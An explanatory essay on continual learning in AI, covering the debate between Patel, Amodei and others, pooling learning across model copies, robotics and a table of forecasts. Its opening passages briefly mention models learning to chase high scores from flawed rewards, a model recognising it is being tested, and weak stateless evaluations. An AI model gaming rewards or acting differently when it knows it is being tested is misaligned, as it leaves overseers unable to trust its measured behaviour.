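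Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game. A developer could change the training objective or the final stage of training so that loss looks worse while the finished product stays just as good. This wouldn't hurt sales, because customers don't choose a product by its loss. Making a model look weak on an ability index, however, usually means selling a weaker product or lying. The same argument applies to stateless runs, in which the agent's memory is switched off, because customers use the agent with its memory on and poor results without it wouldn't hurt sales either.

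Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe because flawed rewards can teach models to pursue high scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

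Loss can still be useful as a limit despite these objections. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki had already acknowledged that such a limit misses advances outside pretraining. They see this as a reason to add other limits, and still think companies should adopt this one. They also expect that a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 can't be compared without one, because the two companies used different text.

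Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add ability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. This list omits an agent's gain from experience, although these measurements would all go out of date sooner if models learned better after release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of staff. These evaluators would be well placed to run the stateless control, which the companies have little reason to make strong.

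## Arguments that learning after deployment will drive progress

How much that omission matters depends on how much of AI's future progress will come from learning after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that current models can't replace human workers because they can't learn on the job. People who replied, including the head of Anthropic, mostly accepted that models have this limitation but disputed how much it matters.

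### Workers who improve with feedback

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours building tools that use language models to tidy interview transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He was impressed by the results, which he rated 5 out of 10, but he had no good way to improve them with feedback, so he still hired people.

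Patel's argument rests on three claims. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements, more than because of raw intelligence. What they learn is too specific to one workplace for a developer to train it into a model beforehand. And a model can't learn it on the job, because it loses whatever it learns in a session when the session ends. If all three are true, models will do parts of many jobs but few whole ones. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

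In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) defended the claim about specific workplaces with a story from a dinner. A biologist said she had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and a model for it would be easy to train. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task.

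Patel's argument depends on the cost of retraining. Suppose the biologist spends 15 minutes a day on the dots and her time costs $60 an hour, so a trained model would save $15 a day. If engineers charge $6,000 to build the pipeline, it takes 400 working days to pay for itself. If an AI agent can build it for $60, it takes four. The argument therefore gets weaker as retraining gets cheaper, even if models never learn the way people do.

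Patel also noted that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company aims to train on enough different tasks that the model generalises to others, rather than to cover every skill this way.

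Patel also pointed to revenue, estimating in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was about 10,000 times smaller than the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. Amodei blamed part of the gap on slow adoption, since a large company has to get a new tool through legal and security reviews before thousands of staff can use it. He also said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years. At that rate, revenue would grow 10,000-fold in four years, but Amodei expected growth to slow.

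### Longer inputs, better notes and cheap retraining

Patel's best-known analogy is a music school where each student gets one attempt at the saxophone. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played either. However good the instructions get, nobody learns to play. Patel was still using the analogy in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, to argue that AI systems can't do whole jobs as well as people if they can only write text files between sessions.

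Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts that the comparison is fair. A model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, look up far more, and write programs to help itself. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as needed. Mowshowitz thinks some of Patel's complaints have simple fixes. Patel had noticed that a model's suggestions for an essay became useful once he had rewritten about four paragraphs himself, and Mowshowitz suggests starting every session with examples of such rewrites. Patel had also complained that Claude Code undid a hard-won optimisation after compaction. Mowshowitz suggests recording the reason for it in a code comment, as a human programmer would.

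Nathan Lambert, replying in the newsletter Interconnects in 2025, called continual learning in Patel's sense "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert thinks models already pick up subtle context quickly, but hardly anyone gives them enough of it. By one model's estimate, everything published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit into existing models' input, though Lambert admitted never having tried this. Lambert doesn't expect such systems to learn as humans do and doesn't think they need to, just as an airliner doesn't need to fly like a bird.

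Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued instead that people seem to learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same with a model. It currently works worse because models are less reliable than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example. Greenblatt thought that both weaknesses were matters of degree and already improving, and that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks.

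Amodei's reply is the most ambitious. He described in-context learning as somewhat weaker and shorter-term than learning on the job, but said that a million tokens can hold days of human learning. He thought this, together with broad training, "may just be enough" for AI systems that match the best human experts across many fields. His main example was programming. A new engineer might need six months to understand a large codebase, whereas a model reads it as input and starts work. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the codebase isn't one of the top complaints about Claude Code.

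Patel raised the strong objection that programming is unusual because the code itself records in writing what earlier workers learned, and few other jobs have such a record.

A video editor's sense of what an audience enjoys isn't written down. Amodei answered that an AI editor could study old interviews, the history of edits and online reactions, and then ask the staff questions. That would recover some of the knowledge, though probably not the part that editors can't put into words.

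The amount of context is also a problem. If a million tokens hold one working week, six months would take about 26 million. Amodei called longer inputs an engineering problem and said quality may drop when a company trains a model on short inputs and then serves it with longer ones. In Epoch's board game, some models did better when the harness summarised their history early, so a larger input isn't yet a reliable substitute for memory.

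The measurements partly support both sides. In the banking experiment, corrections stored as written rules doubled the number of tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved by the last round, so notes can capture much of what an employee would learn from feedback. But the best system on Continual Learning Bench gained only about a quarter of the headroom. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far lower with its own notes than with its reasoning preserved. That fits Patel's complaint that text summaries lose something important, but the remedy was a better harness and required no change to the weights.

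By September 2026 Patel's own podcast was using a product that worked roughly as Lambert and Mowshowitz had suggested. According to the sponsor notes to the episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), his team uses Grok Bot to read interview transcripts, suggest edits based on a file of Patel's preferences and propose clips. The notes are an advertisement, and a human editor still makes the rough cut.

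Another reason few people teach their models much is economic. Mowshowitz points out that companies invest heavily in human employees, some of whom don't earn back their costs for years. A company gets less from teaching a model that it will replace in a few months. Waiting for new models can also achieve a lot. By February 2026, Patel informally rated models at perhaps 7 out of 10 for picking clips, up from the 5 he had given them for his whole set of tasks eight months earlier. The improvement came from new models rather than from anything he had taught the old ones. Written lessons keep more of their value when a new model arrives, because it can read them too.

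### Copies that share what they learn

A person who learns a job can pass on only a little of that skill to others. Patel argued in June 2025 that an AI model, by contrast, could in effect learn every job at once if copies of it worked throughout the economy, each copy learned on the job as a person does, and the developer could combine what they learned. Patel thought such a model might quickly become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms.

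A million copies of a model, each working eight hours a day, would accumulate about 4,000 working years of experience every day, though most of the difficulty is in combining that experience.

The copies could write to a shared store of notes, which is easy to build and to correct. But a store with a million contributors would soon contain far more than any copy can read, so its usefulness would depend on whether a copy could find the right note. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* makes a similar point about memory in general, that a model can't fit arbitrarily many retrieved documents into its input and a developer can't distil every past conversation into the weights.

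Another possibility is to train each copy separately and average the changes to its weights:

new weights = old weights + (1/n) × sum of the changes in all n copies

Averaging the copies' changes works best for lessons that most copies learned. If only one copy in a thousand encountered a certain kind of fraud, averaging shrinks its change to a thousandth of the original size. Adding up the changes instead would preserve the lesson but also add up the side effects. If each copy's training disturbs other abilities in a random direction, the combined disturbance from a thousand copies is about 32 times as large as from one, because the sum of random effects grows with the square root of their number.

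The third approach is to collect the records of all the copies' work and train one new model on them. Patel credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with a version in which specialised agents bring lessons from their work back to a "hive mind" model, which learns from them in batches. AgiBot's robot fleets and Cursor's coding model already did something similar on a smaller scale. The approach avoids averaging, but it needs customers' permission to use the records, and a bank is unlikely to let its conversations train a model that rival banks also use. It also needs a way to reject false lessons and to avoid applying one company's local lessons at another, since status 9 means "cancelled" at one company and "delivered" at another.

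A model could in principle learn both meanings if it can infer from its input which company it is working for. Chan's talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, given at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, presented tests of a related idea. When a model can infer the current task from its context, training may be able to direct each change to the weights that matter for that task and disturb the others less. If this works at scale, conflicting lessons would be less of an obstacle to pooling.

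Patel himself had become more cautious about pooling by December 2025. He expected the first thousand copies of an AI consultant to learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth very little that the others had missed. He guessed that the benefit might follow a power law:

error rate = constant × (number of copies)^−a

Going from a thousand copies to a million cuts errors by half if a is 0.1, and by seven eighths if a is 0.3. Nobody has measured a for office work. The closest evidence comes from robots, where a fleet of 96 needed about as many robot-hours to halve its failures as a fleet of 16, so there was little sign of diminishing returns. But all 96 robots were packing the same kind of phone, so the comparison doesn't show whether lessons from one job help with another.

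Computing power may also limit the speed of progress. Greenblatt cautioned that if learning efficiently from each example takes a lot of computation, pooling experience could bring much slower progress than Patel first suggested. Patel came to doubt that the first company to make continual learning work would pull far ahead. He expected an early, partial version that competitors would soon copy and improve, as they had with previous advances. He noted that earlier feedback loops, such as using chat users' engagement to improve a product, had done little to reduce competition.

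### A world too big to train for

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed base a more general argument on their "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital interview about their company Oak Lab, they conclude that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and that the agent has to keep updating it.

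The argument for learning after deployment would hold even if the world never changed. Suppose a million companies each have 100 facts about their databases that an agent needs, and a model can store 10,000 such facts. If its developer chooses them in advance, the model contains 0.01% of the total and nothing about almost every company. A model of the same size that learns after deployment can store all 100 facts about the company using it, and replace them when it is moved to another. Making the fixed model a hundred times larger would raise its coverage only to 1%.

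In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver also argued that progress from imitating people is slowing, and that an agent that learns only from human data can't easily discover what people don't know. They expected future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results. Rewards would be based on signals from the environment, such as a change in a person's heart rate or an exam result, and not just on a human judge's opinion of an answer.

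The success of broad training counts against this view. Amodei recalls that the first GPT model learned from a narrow range of mostly literary text and didn't generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a much wider sample of the web, and models of that period could do things nobody had trained them to do. When Amodei gave one a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough statistical regression. A model that has learned something general enough can handle a situation missing from its training data, so training doesn't need to cover every situation. Amodei concedes it is a puzzle that models need trillions of words when people learn from far fewer, but he doubts that it matters.

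In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that researchers spent years on the wrong problems, especially forgetting in small networks, a problem that larger models and broad pretraining later reduced anyway. He suggests that large models learn more partly because new learning interferes less with what they have already learned, so they can retain a rare pattern until they next encounter it.

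Lampinen doesn't think scale has solved continual learning, because models still lack positive transfer. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. Language models have learned from a huge number of tasks, yet they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that background should allow. Lampinen suspects this is partly because of the sharp boundary between what a model learns from its input and what it learns in its weights. Animal brains also have several kinds of memory, but the timescales of those memories overlap.

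Sutton and Lampinen both think something important is missing, but they disagree about forgetting. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, though experiments on that method mostly tested loss of plasticity. Lampinen thinks ordinary scaling has already solved much of the problem.

Sutton and Javed also differ from many developers over synthetic data, which they call "a big mistake". *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes an experiment with the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the main improvements in data were better filtering and better synthetic text. Synthetic data can't contain a particular company's secrets, but it has evidently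 helped models learn general skills.

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tests continual learning in the big-world conditions that Sutton and Javed describe. It uses five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, during which 25 product configurations came into production. Older products stayed in production as new ones arrived, and the machines produced too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. These were specialised prediction models, however, so the result doesn't show how a large pretrained model would have done.

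The big world hypothesis is most convincing for local facts, such as the silent transmitters in Continual Learning Bench's radio task, and less convincing for skills, which carry over from one place to another. An agent can handle many local facts by keeping notes, so one can accept the hypothesis without concluding that the agent's weights must change.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Patel sees robotics as the clearest evidence that models don't learn the way humans do. A person with very little practice can do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware is already good enough. He argues that robots still need an algorithm that learns as quickly as that person. Without one, companies have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry, and the next home will still differ from those.

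According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the interview, Amodei disagrees that robotics depends on human-like learning, because he thinks there are several other ways to make progress, including larger datasets and simulation. He expects robotics to follow very capable AI by perhaps a year or two.

Whether data from a thousand homes is enough depends on what a robot needs to have seen before. Suppose a kitchen has 20 features that affect the work, such as the type of drawer handle. If the robot can work only in kitchens it has already seen, more data will hardly help, because it will still fail in every new one. If it can combine familiar parts, more data can help a great deal. When each feature has a 98% chance of being familiar, 67% of new kitchens will have no unfamiliar features. Raising that chance to 99.9% raises the share of such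 kitchens to 98%.

The robot experiments suggest that current models are in between. Adding Weave's laundry data to a general model halved the number of interventions, which is evidence that broad data helps. But a model that had kept its old skills almost perfectly in familiar scenes often failed when the camera or the lighting changed. Practice on the job also achieved results that demonstrations alone had not. AgiBot's models eventually beat people operating the robots remotely, so a quick human learner isn't the upper limit that Patel's example implies.

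Most likely, broad training will get a robot to the point where it usually succeeds, and practice will provide most of the remaining reliability. Much of that practice could happen in a developer's fleet before the robot reaches a customer. In the home, the robot mainly has to learn where things are, which it can record on a map.

### Progress in 2026 with fixed weights

In November 2026, Patel said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard math questions, but can't be his video editor. Models that don't change after release had made some of the largest advances in the history of the field, so progress didn't require continual learning.

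The mathematics is weaker evidence against Patel's original argument. A proof depends on rules that are the same everywhere, and a computer can check it, whereas an editor has to learn one person's taste from vague feedback. None of the four arguments implied that fixed models would fail at mathematics. The proofs fit part of what Silver and Sutton wrote, since reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is learning from experience, although the models got that experience before release.

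The claim that learning after deployment would be the main source of progress held up less well over the year. Patel himself changed his mind. In December 2025 he called it "super implausible" that an automated AI researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build human-like intelligence. By November 2026 he expected roughly that route to lead to superintelligence by 2030. He now argues that computers can check many results of AI research, such as how well a model predicts new text or how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. Systems that are narrowly good at such research could then produce models that learn as broadly as people do. On this view, AI research can be automated without continual learning and will later produce it.

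Other researchers still see continual learning as a possible obstacle. In the September discussion, Patel asked what technical reason would best explain the absence of superintelligence in 2036. Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named failures both to generalise and to solve continual learning, though he considered this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that each new model amazes people, then begins to seem dumb after a month or so. He attributes this partly to models' poor judgement and their difficulty checking their own work. The latter is also one of the two weaknesses Greenblatt identified.

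### A separate ability or a result of the others

Models also got better at learning from practice during 2026. In July, leading models showed no improvement over 30 games of Earthborne Rangers, but by December the newest ones improved substantially over ten games, with their weights fixed throughout. This raises the possibility that continual learning isn't a separate problem and will keep improving as a by-product of general ability.

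A more capable model should also be better at learning from experience, because it should write clearer notes, try more sensible experiments and be better at recognising its mistakes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", according to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode list. If that is also why they learn poorly from experience, fixing one problem should help with the other. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, went further in a conversation that Interconnects quotes, asking Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly.

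Results so far suggest that adapting within a short game differs from improving over many hours. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people did, yet it isn't on Epoch's list of the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Adapting within a short game requires a good guess about the rules, and improving over many hours also requires keeping the right lessons and discarding the wrong ones.

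A stronger model may gain less because it has less to learn, as Claude Opus 5 did on Continual AutoResearch, so raw gains can't settle the question.

An evaluator could distinguish between the two explanations by plotting many models' normalised gain against their general ability. If learning is a by-product of general ability, models with the same general ability should gain about the same from practice, so the points should lie close to one line. A model well above the line would have some ability to learn beyond what its general ability explains. For example, if models with an index score of 160 usually gain 20% of their headroom and a new one gains 45%, its developer has probably improved learning directly. The evaluator would need to test every model in the same harness, then again in its own company's harness.

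No one has published such a chart with enough models to settle the question. Even a close fit would have two interpretations, because the companies that improve general ability may also be training their models to keep better notes. Learning from deployment can also improve general ability, as when a developer trains the next release on records of the last one's work. A chart of releases can't separate the effect of those records from the effect of other training data.

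Learning that updates a model's weights is the most plausible candidate for a separate advance. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models already have two very good kinds of memory, the knowledge in their weights and the contents of their input, but no way to move information from one to the other. It suggests that recent methods could make this possible sooner than most people assume. The experiments with self-distillation and sparse memory are encouraging, but they used fairly small models. A sudden advance remains possible, though Patel expects more gradual progress, like the improvement of in-context learning in the years after GPT-3.

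### How the forecasts stand

People have made dated forecasts about continual learning since at least 2025. Transformer reports two from Anthropic. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems", and the researcher Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, answered Patel's first essay with a forecast that Mowshowitz reproduces. The table shows the status of these and other forecasts in early December 2026.

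| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Open |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Even odds of flexible online learning by the end of 2028 | Open |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Weekly, then daily, fine-tuning that includes data from real work, starting in early 2027 | Cursor did this sooner, for one coding product |
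| Lambert, 2025 | Better management of users' context in 2026, and a feeling of rapid adaptation in 2027 | First part broadly right, second part open |
| Douglas, before 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not met on the published measurements |
| Patel, December 2025 | A first version from a major lab in 2026, human-level learning 5 to 10 years later | First part debatable, second part open |
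| Amodei, February 2026 | A good chance of a solution within one or two years | Open until early 2028 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | About even odds of an AI video editor as good as a person with six months' experience, in one to three years | Not yet, according to Patel |

Douglas's forecast is the only one whose deadline is close. The best models now improve with practice on an unfamiliar game, and a few products learn from their users, but agents still forget, misread feedback and follow outdated notes. On a generous reading, the year's progress is satisfying, but the problem still seems unsolved.

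The forecasts are difficult to score because most use words like "solved" without naming a test. The exception is Patel's question in the February interview about when he would have no preference between a human video editor and an AI one, after each had worked for him for six months. He could run that comparison with a human and an AI who start on the same day, and add a second AI that starts each week with no memory of the previous one.
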